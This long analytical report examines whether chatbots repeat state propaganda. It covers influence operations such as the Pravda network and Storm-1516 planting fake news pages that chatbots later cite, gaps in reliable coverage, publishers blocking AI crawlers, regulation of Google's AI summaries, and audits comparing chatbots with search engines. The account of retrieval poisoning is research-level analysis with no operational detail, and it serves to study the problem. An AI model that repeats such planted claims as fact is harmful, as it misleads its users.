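Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that uses fake local news sites, shows how a lie can create its own gap in coverage. It has spread false stories that Ukrainian officials embezzled Western aid to buy luxury goods. According to Sadeghi, the purchases attributed to Volodymyr Zelensky included the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus, the Tenuta il Palagio villa in Tuscany and a superyacht called My Legacy. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

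These properties exist and had ordinary web pages before the stories began. But nobody would have had a reason to publish a page saying that Zelensky hadn't bought them, so the claim started with no coverage contradicting it, as nearly every newly invented claim does. The same applies to invented people such as "Greg Robertson", supposedly a Secret Service agent who found a wiretap at Donald Trump's home. The agency has no record of him, and several chatbots that NewsGuard tested cited the fake newspapers that had made him up.

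The finding that chatbots repeat new lies where coverage is missing is therefore partly true by definition. Cases where coverage exists are more informative. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, all except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia and rejected the Kremlin's denials. Russia has promoted those denials heavily, so a large volume of propaganda evidently isn't enough to make most chatbots repeat it when reliable reporting is plentiful.

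Sadeghi nevertheless blames saturation, arguing that chatbots will almost inevitably repeat a falsehood once dozens of front sites have published it. The Storm-1516 cases fit that view, but missing coverage would explain them just as well. Sadeghi doesn't compare them with equally obscure stories that appeared on only one site.

A study by the British think tank Demos comes closer to that comparison. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. One claim was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products. Demos tested models from five companies in English, German and French. Models from all five companies cited the foundation favourably at least once, and 16.6% of answers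 either endorsed its claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 52% rejected or debunked them.

Ten articles are very few compared with the Pravda network's output, so an outlet evidently doesn't need to publish millions of pages to get into chatbots' answers. But other sites repost the foundation's stories, and Demos attributes much of the foundation's visibility to technical details that made its pages easy for AI systems to find. OpenAI objected that the model Demos tested had since been retired and had never powered the public ChatGPT.

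The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, looked specifically for data voids, in this case subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI put questions about these subjects to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

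These rates include answers that attribute the claim to Russia or warn that it may be false. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all 128 answers. In one test, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. When asked eight times, Mistral sometimes answered yes without a caveat and sometimes said there was no evidence.

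GDI's results show that even in late 2026, models can do badly on subjects with little coverage. But GDI chose only such subjects, so its figures can't show how much better the same models would have done on subjects with more coverage. GDI's rates also aren't comparable with the 5% reported by Alyukov and colleagues, who counted only answers that confirmed the false claim.

### Russian state media in ordinary answers

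*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study from the think tank ISD, examined a wider range of Russian sources. It analyzed 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to questions about NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% of the answers cited Russian state media, sites linked to Russian intelligence or sites from known influence operations. The EU has sanctioned many of these sources.

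Only two links went to the Pravda network. Chatbots were evidently more likely to cite other Russian outlets than the sites that had supposedly flooded the web to influence them. This counts against the strongest claims about flooding, although one copy on the right website can still matter. In three languages, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an obscure Azerbaijani website had reposted. Blocking only RT's own addresses would not have excluded that copy.

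The share of answers containing Russian sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for questions biased towards Russia and 24% for "malicious" requests for material supporting a fixed opinion. Russian sources appeared in nearly a quarter of answers about Ukrainian military recruitment, but rarely in answers about refugees.

Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids may explain the differences between topics. That is possible, but ISD didn't count how many reliable pages the chatbots could have retrieved for each question, and Western newspapers have covered Ukraine's recruitment problems extensively. Russian media may simply publish more about recruitment than about refugees. The questions also differed in more than their subject. One asked for examples of men forced off the street into the army, while the neutral question about refugees asked how European states support them.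 ISD measured only which sources appeared, not whether the answers endorsed them, and concludes that it lacks the data to tell whether large-scale grooming is happening.

### When bad sources are plentiful and good ones scarce

In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were abundant and reliable ones were sparse. We would expect this if gaps and flooding reinforce each other. NPR doesn't give the size of the effect or say how much each condition contributes, so we can't tell from its report which matters more.

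*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examines what happens when someone fills a gap in coverage. Researchers tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that an accredited fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the others. They repeated disinformation in 3% of all answers and left it unclear whether the claim was true in another 16%, so missing fact-checks may lead to vague answers more often than to false ones.

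Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have already spread widely, so the debunked fabrications probably had more copies online than the rest. If the number of copies were decisive, models should have done worse on the debunked ones. They did better, which favours the missing-coverage explanation. However, widely shared claims also attract ordinary news coverage, so the improvement may come from those articles rather than the fact-checks. The researchers think the benefit comes mainly through training, because models used the vocabulary of corrections published before their training ended. If so, missing coverage can weaken a model's answer before it runs any search.

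### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers would need to vary the number of copies of a false claim and the number of reliable pages independently. If flooding matters in its own right, adding copies should produce more false answers even when reliable coverage stays the same. If the gaps matter instead, a handful of copies should produce about as many false answers as thousands, and one reliable page should sharply reduce them. Experiments that create data voids around invented subjects can test this directly, though only on a small scale.

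To test this with real propaganda, researchers could compare claims that the Pravda network copied hundreds of times with equally obscure false claims that only a few sites carried. They would have to count the reliable pages on each claim beforehand, then ask the chatbots about all the claims on the same day, in the same neutral wording. None of the audits so far has done this.

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives when the questions came from those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Either flooding or missing coverage could explain the difference, since propaganda stories usually have more copies and less coverage from reliable sources than ordinary news. The study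 has enough questions to make it practical to compare the two explanations by counting the copies and the reliable pages for each question and checking which count better predicts a false answer.

Researchers could also ask chatbots every day about a new rumour, starting before the first fact-check appears. If false answers became rarer after the fact-check while the number of copies of the rumour kept growing, missing coverage would be the better explanation. If false answers became more common as copies multiplied before anyone had published a correction, that would support flooding.

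Researchers can also remove copies of a claim from a chatbot's searches. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Sites on the list appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without it and in one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. A larger trial with the same design could show whether removing a network's pages changes what chatbots tell people, or whether the chatbots find the same claim elsewhere.

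## The case that publishers' blocking of AI crawlers tilts the evidence

A chatbot can miss reliable coverage of a subject because the publisher blocks AI crawlers. Suppose the magazine that tested the Osperra filter blocks them all, while the filter's maker and the blog that copies the maker block none. A chatbot may then find only sales material. Some researchers worry that this is happening across the web, because reputable publishers block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do.

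The argument is that news publishers tell AI crawlers to stay away while most unreliable sites don't, so crawlers that comply leave the publishers' pages out of the search index and weaker pages take their place in the results. This can happen without anyone planting content to influence the chatbot, and the user can't see which sources are missing.

The damage would depend on how much reliable coverage existed beforehand. Suppose again that a search system is 50 times as likely to select a given reliable page as a given planted one. On a subject with 100 reliable pages, ten planted pages would make up 0.2% of the results, or 0.4% if blocking removed half the reliable pages. On a subject with one reliable page, the planted share would rise from 17% to 100% if that page's publisher blocked the crawler. Blocking should therefore matter most for local news, product tests and specialist reporting,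 where one or two outlets may be the only reliable sources.

### How reputable and misinformation sites treat AI crawlers

The main evidence comes from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026), which compared the robots.txt files of reputable and misinformation sites. It took its lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose reviewers rate news sites by hand. The 3,369 reputable sites had high ratings for accuracy and credibility and were either close to the political centre or classed as pro-science. The 710 misinformation sites had low ratings and a label such as "questionable source" or "conspiracy-pseudoscience". Most of the sites were in English. The study left out the many sites with middling ratings.

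The researchers fetched each site's robots.txt from seven places around the world and looked for rules about 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a working file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites told at least one AI crawler to stay off the whole site. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have a robots.txt file. Among all sites that were online, with or without a working file, the shares were about 58% and 7%.

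Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, and misinformation sites 0.77. The 15.5 figure is less certain than the 60% because it is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. About 40% of reputable sites disallowed no AI crawlers, and only about 25% disallowed more than ten. For the overall average to reach 15.5, that 25% would have to average about 47 crawlers, and the longest list in the study has 54. Reputable sites clearly have longer lists, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

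Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tracked the trend over time using the Internet Archive's copies of the files. In September 2023, 23% of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. OpenAI had published instructions for blocking its crawlers only a month earlier, on 7 August, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. The share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

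These totals include sites that block only training crawlers. Blocking those crawlers doesn't directly affect live retrieval, so the figures for individual crawlers are more useful here.

| Date | Reputable sites disallowing GPTBot (training) | Reputable sites disallowing ChatGPT-User (live fetches) | Misinformation sites disallowing GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 16.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
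| January 2024 | 45.1% | 25.3% | 2.2% |
| May 2024 | 52.8% | 34.9% | 1.9% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 45.3% | 4.8% |

Blocks on OpenAI's training crawler levelled off in 2024, while blocks on the program that fetches pages for users kept growing. Publishers also reacted to news about particular companies. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler had ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable sites changed their files from partly allowing the crawler to blocking it completely.

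Large sites may manage crawlers more carefully, whatever they publish. Fifteen misinformation sites ranked among the world's 10,000 most visited, and the researchers could reach 14 of them. Four of the 14 (29%) limited AI crawlers, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general. Fourteen sites are too few for a firm conclusion, but size does seem to matter. It doesn't explain the whole difference, because the researchers also found a clear gap between the two groups among less popular sites.

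### Blocks that robots.txt doesn't show

A site can also refuse a crawler at the server, whatever its robots.txt file contains. To test for this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under a neutral name, then again under the names ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, changing nothing else. A site that answered the neutral request but refused one under a crawler's name was apparently blocking that crawler. A final request under the neutral name let the researchers discard sites whose responses had changed for some other reason.

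Reputable and misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot almost equally often, at 24.8% and 25.6%. For Anthropic-AI, an older name, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. Nearly half of the 486 reputable sites that refused both names also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both.

This result weakens the argument considerably. Reputable sites were about 14 times as likely as misinformation sites to disallow ClaudeBot in robots.txt (42% against 3%), but servers can also block the crawler. Counting both methods, between 42% and 67% of reputable sites were closed to ClaudeBot, compared with 26% to 29% of misinformation sites, depending on how many sites used both. Reputable sites were therefore only roughly twice as likely to be closed. ClaudeBot collects training text, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with a search crawler.

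Some of the unannounced blocks may come from companies such as Cloudflare, which relay requests to their customers' websites and can refuse a crawler before it reaches the site. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers on websites new to its network unless the owner chose to admit them. Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare has also stopped treating Perplexity as a verified bot and now blocks it, although Perplexity disputes Cloudflare's reasons.

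Counts based on robots.txt can miss crawler blocks enforced on Cloudflare's network, because these need not leave any trace in the file. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) searched 496 robots.txt files for sections that Cloudflare writes for its customers and found them in one. That result doesn't show how many of the sites used Cloudflare to refuse crawlers.

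Default blocking could narrow or widen the gap between how often good and bad sites block AI crawlers. A default applies to a conspiracy blog as much as to a local newspaper, which should narrow the gap. But anyone who publishes to influence chatbots has a strong reason to switch the block off, while a hobbyist who carefully tests water filters may never notice the setting, which could widen it. The robots.txt comparison ends in May 2025, before Cloudflare's change, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

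### Blocks on training and blocks on search

Newer counts show that publishers distinguish between crawlers. FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, examined 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026 for *Robots.txt as strategic intent*. It found that 39 fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but only 16 blocked its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Twenty-three blocked GPTBot but gave OAI-SearchBot at least some access. FT Strategies chose the publishers to show a range of practices, so the figures don't describe the news industry as a whole.

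The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations, tracks which AI crawlers about 500 publishers block. About half of the publishers block none, according to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. The table gives the share of publishers that disallow each company's crawlers.

| Company | Training crawler | Search crawler | Fetches for a user |
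|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38.1% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Anthropic | 37.5% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Perplexity | none listed | 29.7% | 18.7% |

*Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) gives a much higher number. Of almost 100 leading British and American news sites, 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler used for retrieval. The 71% counts any site that blocks at least one of four crawlers, so the share closed to a particular chatbot is lower. One of the four, Claude-Web, isn't among the three crawlers that Anthropic now documents, so blocking it may have no effect. The sample also consists of the biggest sites, which are more likely to block crawlers. The digital PR company BuzzStream did the count, and its *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* adds that 18% of the sites blocked no AI crawlers.

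Reputable news sites differ in whether they block AI crawlers. The BBC, the New York Times and the Associated Press blocked every crawler that BuzzStream checked, while Politico and The Independent allowed them all, as did Fox News and GB News. Policies also change. Tobitt lists the Wall Street Journal among the sites that blocked everything in January 2026, but FT Strategies found that the Journal's site allowed OpenAI's crawlers in July.

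Blocking rates may also differ greatly by language. Thunderbit, a software vendor, checked sites from the world's top 10,000 and found that 88% of German news sites and 80% of French ones blocked AI crawlers, compared with none of the Russian ones. Each national group is probably small, but if the pattern holds, Russian outlets would be relatively easy for a chatbot to reach on subjects that German and French outlets also cover.

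Businesses with something to sell rarely block AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that 3.2% blocked a training crawler and 0.5% a search crawler. The startups were young software and finance companies. A maker of water filters might behave differently, but it has the same reason to want chatbots to read its pages. The tilt may therefore favour marketing over journalism at least as much as it favours misinformation over news, and shopping questions are a large part of what people ask chatbots.

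The 60% in the robots.txt comparison is therefore an overestimate of how much reputable news is missing from live answers. In the two broader counts, about one publisher in five blocks the search crawler behind ChatGPT. That could still remove the only good page on a narrow subject.

### Why publishers block

Publishers' most immediate complaint is that readers who get an answer from an AI system don't visit the site that reported it. When Google shows an AI summary, users click a conventional result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there is no summary, and click a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. The figures are from the Pew Research Center, reported by 陳 (2026) in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*, an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome. Google doesn't show summaries for a random set of questions, so the summaries may not cause the whole difference, but sites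 that earn money from advertising still have reason to worry.

Publishers also object to unpaid use. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at the Telegraph, told BuzzStream that there was "almost no value exchange" and that AI companies wouldn't pay for the text they had trained their models on. Some publishers, including the New York Times, have gone to court, and a publisher suing over copying would weaken its position by continuing to allow the crawlers.

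Other publishers want to charge for the content that crawlers take for free. Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, argues that "without scarcity, marketplaces won't exist". Tobitt reports that he suggested all publishers block the crawlers together, even if only for 72 hours, to show their strength. Katsur also told publishers that it is never too late to start, because chatbots have to keep returning for current news. Publishers therefore have more leverage over retrieval than over text that companies have already collected.

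FT Strategies adds that a robots.txt file is a dated public record, which a publisher could use in negotiations or as evidence before a regulator. A publisher may also block the crawler of a company it has a deal with. El País disallows PerplexityBot, although the newspaper's owner has a partnership with Perplexity. Publishers can deliver articles to partners through private feeds instead. Counts of blocked crawlers therefore overstate how much journalism AI companies can't use, though nobody outside the companies involved knows by how much.

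### What blocking costs a publisher

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026), the best study of how blocking AI crawlers affects readership, found that publishers lost readers by blocking them. A publisher might hope that blocking would keep readers who would otherwise settle for a chatbot's answer. The study's main sample was 30 newspaper publishers, 24 of which blocked AI crawlers at some point, mostly in the second half of 2023.

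Because publishers blocked at different times, the researchers could compare each one with others that had not yet blocked or never did. They measured the change in a publisher's weekly visits after its first block and subtracted the change over the same weeks at the comparison publishers. If visits fell by 10% at newspapers that blocked in September and by 3% at those that hadn't, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 7%. The method assumes that traffic at the two groups would have moved in parallel without the blocks. It did move in parallel before them, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

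The estimates for the first six weeks, converted to percentages, were similar in three sets of traffic data.

| Traffic data | Estimated change in visits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| Comscore, a panel of human users | −6% | −14% to +2% |

Of the three estimates, only SimilarWeb's has an interval that excludes zero. The Comscore data matter most to a publisher because they track human users, and a site that blocks crawlers could lose machine visits without losing any readers. But the Comscore estimate is the least certain of the three, and it fell to about 2% when Zhao and Berman used a second statistical method.

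Assigning random blocking dates to the publishers produced no comparable decline, and a recent fall in traffic did not predict blocking. Of the 24 publishers that blocked, 19 changed nothing else in robots.txt around that time. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but only six publishers never blocked, so one or two unusual newspapers could still affect the comparison.

Among the 500 largest news sites, the estimated loss was about 7% for the top 50, 3% for the next 50 and nothing for the rest, though only the first figure approached statistical significance. Even for the large publishers, the effect was indistinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. The analysis also stops before Google introduced AI summaries in May 2024, and it covers a period when far fewer people searched with chatbots than do now. The loss could now be larger, because there are more chatbot users to lose,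 or smaller, because AI answers send so few readers to their sources.

It is also unclear why visits would fall so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so people thought of visiting them less. But many of the early blocks targeted training crawlers, and a model already trained on a newspaper doesn't lose that material within six weeks. Blocks on live retrieval could reduce visits that fast, but chatbots sent news sites little traffic in 2023. Until someone finds the mechanism, the 7% is best treated as a warning that blocking may hurt publishers. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024, so the trend toward blocking can reverse.

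### One crawler for search and AI answers

For a long time, publishers could not keep their articles out of AI Overviews, the AI summaries above Google's ordinary search results, without disappearing from those results too. Googlebot collects pages for both, so a publisher would have had to block it. Publishers can separately refuse Google-Extended in robots.txt, but that covers the Gemini chatbot, not AI Overviews. Of the 70 publishers that FT Strategies studied, 33 fully block Google-Extended and none blocks Googlebot.

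Newspapers that block every other AI crawler have had to keep allowing Googlebot, which has probably protected Google's AI answers from the tilt in evidence. Regulators are now helping publishers get out of this position.

The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (Sinico, 2025) reports that it concerns whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their content out of its AI search summaries. The CMA, the UK competition regulator, was the first of the two to impose requirements. On 3 June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search. Google must also credit publishers with clear links and let them refuse the use of their content for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Google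 has nine months, until March 2027, to comply in full.

In June, Google began testing a switch that lets site owners opt out of its AI search features. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* promises that opting out won't affect a site's ranking in ordinary results, but a site that opts out gets no traffic from the AI features. Sites remain included unless the owner changes the setting, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google had made the switch available worldwide by the start of September, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*.

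The Commission has been asking whether the switch gives publishers a real choice. In July it sent them a questionnaire asking whether they planned to opt out and what would persuade them to, The Next Web reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. The answers could decide the investigation, according to Foo in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*. A publisher that opts out alone may lose its place in the summary to a competitor. In June, publishers also lacked the click data they needed to weigh that loss, Southern (2026) notes in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*. Google has since released reports on how sites perform in its AI features.

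On 29 October 2026, five French publishing and digital marketing groups announced a complaint to the European Commission about Google's AI Overviews and its conversational search, AI Mode, which launched in France in July. They object that Google uses their articles, without giving them effective control, to produce answers that replace visits to their sites. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures. The Commission's investigation could lead to binding changes or fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

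If many reputable publishers use the switch and unreliable sites don't, the remedy could tilt Google's AI answers too. Regulators may reasonably accept that as a side effect of giving publishers a fair choice. The remedy also gives Google a reason to pay for the articles it would otherwise lose, which is part of what the CMA intends.

### Who should pay for good sources

Publishers reply that they are not responsible for the quality of a chatbot's answers. Reporting costs money, they argue, and a company that sells answers based on it should pay for it as it pays for chips and electricity. When the CMA announced its order, Theo Bamber of the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, welcomed it as a step toward an economy in which "premium content is properly respected and fairly compensated" (City AM, *Google hit with UK-first AI crackdown over publisher content*).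 Cross-Kovoor (2026), in the trade publication VideoWeek, adds that Google's free access to journalism may make it harder for publishers to get payment from anyone else.

This is a strong reply to the suggestion that publishers should open their sites for the public good. A newspaper that gives its work away and loses its readers may eventually have no reporters, which would leave chatbots with even fewer reliable sources. The reply is also right that a block doesn't force a chatbot to use a bad page, since the chatbot could say that it found no reliable source it was allowed to read. But NewsGuard's audits suggest that chatbots now decline to answer less often than they used to.

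But who should pay is a separate question from whether the tilt exists. Users get the same worse answer whether or not the AI company is at fault. Payment might also reach only some of the sources that matter. AI companies have the most to gain from deals with large publishers, whose stories other outlets often cover as well. If the only magazine to have tested the Osperra is too small for them to approach, its test may stay blocked even if they pay the New York Times.

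## The case that chatbots resist false claims better than search engines do

Planted pages and gaps in coverage affect ordinary search engines as well as chatbots. Someone who doesn't trust a chatbot to check a rumour will probably type the same question into Google, which may return the same propaganda sites. Some researchers therefore think people overstate the danger from chatbots. Audits usually measure chatbots against a perfect score, but the fairer comparison is with the page of links that people would otherwise read. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that traditional search was never perfectly useful or neutral either.

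### Thirty questions for chatbots and search engines

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put the same questions to chatbots and search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one leading question. They did not include the malign prompts that NewsGuard uses in its own audits.

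NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into the six chatbots most used in the United States, all with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR ran them through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three showed above their results. The tests produced 180 chatbot answers, 120 pages of search results and 62 AI summaries, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

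NPR checked whether each AI answer opened by giving the correct answer or challenging the false premise, accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and anything in between as "muddled". A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically.

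Chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel reports that they left the story entirely unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 search engine pages (15%). AI summaries debunked most of the stories but did worse than chatbots, and they left stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary search results did.

Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's came between the two on both counts. The poor overall result for the three search engines' summaries is therefore weak evidence of how Google's performed.

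### How the grading affects the comparison

The 7% counts only complete failures. If about three quarters of the 180 answers debunked the false claim and 12 were complete failures, roughly 33 were muddled. Counting those as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about 25%, above the 15% for search results.

But that stricter comparison would be unfair to chatbots, because the rule for search results was also lenient. A page with nine false links passed if a tenth gave accurate background, even if that link never mentioned the claim. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a chatbot was less likely than a page of results to offer the false story with nothing to counter it.

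Even that difference comes from only 15 stories. Each story has eight pages of results, so two difficult stories could have produced 16 of the 18 search failures. The search total also includes Yandex, which might do worse than the others on Russian propaganda. If 12 of the failures had come from Yandex, the other three search engines would have failed on 6 of 90 pages, the same rate as the chatbots.

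A page of links also contains no answer, so grading it can't show what a reader would believe afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes trials that measured this directly. The institute recruited 2,858 people in Britain and tested their beliefs about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Each person then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and took the test again. Knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount with both. This is good evidence that chatbots needn't leave people worse informed than search engines do, but it doesn't show that they leave people better informed. All four topics also have plenty of reliable coverage, unlike a week-old propaganda story.

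### Why a chatbot might do better

A search engine looks for pages that match the question, so a search for why something happened can favour pages that claim it did, whereas a chatbot can reject the premise. In June 2026 Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out that the premise was false.

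Chatbots can also comment on where a claim comes from. One false story was about a huge online petition for Taiwan's president to resign, and ChatGPT's answer noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. This ability may explain much of the chatbots' advantage. NPR found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned outlets about as often as search engines linked to them, so the chatbots apparently made better use of similar sources.

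Searching across languages may also help. Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert who found chatbots summarising Turkish debunkings, now prefers to start with a chatbot when researching an unfamiliar subject. He also recommends telling it to look at the evidence again after its first answer, which usually improves the second. The experiment graded only first answers, so a user who does this might get better results than it recorded.

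### Which sources chatbots cite

Chatbots that weigh sources well should mostly cite credible ones. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local news. The researchers worded each claim six ways, three as someone checking it might and three as someone who believed it might. They put all 600 prompts to each assistant through its website, with web search switched on, and looked up the cited sites' credibility ratings.

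| Assistant | Average sources per conversation | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

The percentages for credible and non-credible sources exclude unrated sites, and the rest of the rated sources had middling ratings. Very few of the rated sources were non-credible, but GPT-5 cited so many sources that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. The war in Ukraine was among the worst topics, with about 130 citations of disinformation sites across all four assistants, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network.

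Prompts from a believer made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, which could be chance. The time GPT-5 spent reasoning may matter more. In the 58 conversations where it automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode, 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% in the rest. However, the prompts that triggered the switch may have differed from the others in other ways.

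These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Every claim already had a fact-check, and about 89% of the conversations with each OpenAI model cited at least one fact-checking site. Vykopal and colleagues also didn't run the claims through a search engine. Good citations don't guarantee a correct answer either. Perplexity had the best sources in this study, but it repeated nearly half of the false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which used recent news stories and more hostile prompts.

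Two studies compare the sources of Google's AI Overviews with ordinary search results, and their findings conflict. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches and scored each site's reputation from 0 to 1. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, while those on the first page of results averaged 0.61. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues used 3,611 health questions and checked individual pages for features such as a qualified author and a funding disclosure. The Overviews' sources scored slightly worse than the top five search results on four of six criteria and no better on the other two.

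The studies probably disagree because they used different measures. A reputable site can carry an unsigned page, and the top five results may be better than the first page as a whole. The subject doesn't explain the disagreement, since Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cited more reputable sites on health as well. They also had no score for about half of the links in the search results, so neither study settles whether Overviews choose better sources than ordinary search.

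### Real citations that don't fit the question

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of how chatbots use sources. The researchers put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, to ten models from five companies. They chose subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, where answers require expertise and businesses have something to sell. Another language model graded 761,495 of the resulting citations.

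The grader judged 27.1% of the citations to be the wrong type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. In 30.6%, the chatbot's sentence misrepresented the cited page or was not supported by it. In 5.1%, the page's purpose conflicted with the question, as when an advertisement is cited as evidence for a fact.

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. Larger models from the same company did little better than smaller ones, so Seo and colleagues suspect that the companies' search systems matter more than the models.

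Between 71.3% and 96.1% of answers contained at least one flawed citation, depending on the model. This measure makes the problem look worse than it is, because an answer with a dozen links counts even if only one is flawed. A flawed citation also doesn't make an answer wrong. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, although Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health and Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. Agnoli and colleagues likewise found no relationship between an Overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it.

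The study weakens the usual reassurance that users can check the links, because in many cases they would find a page that doesn't support the answer, or one written by a company with something to sell. It doesn't show that search engines do better, since Seo and colleagues didn't grade pages of search results.

### When the warning comes too late

Chatbots don't always discount bad sources. NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or the stories it failed to debunk may have had little other coverage, as Wack's working paper would suggest. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that some chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit confused established publications with Russian imitations of them.

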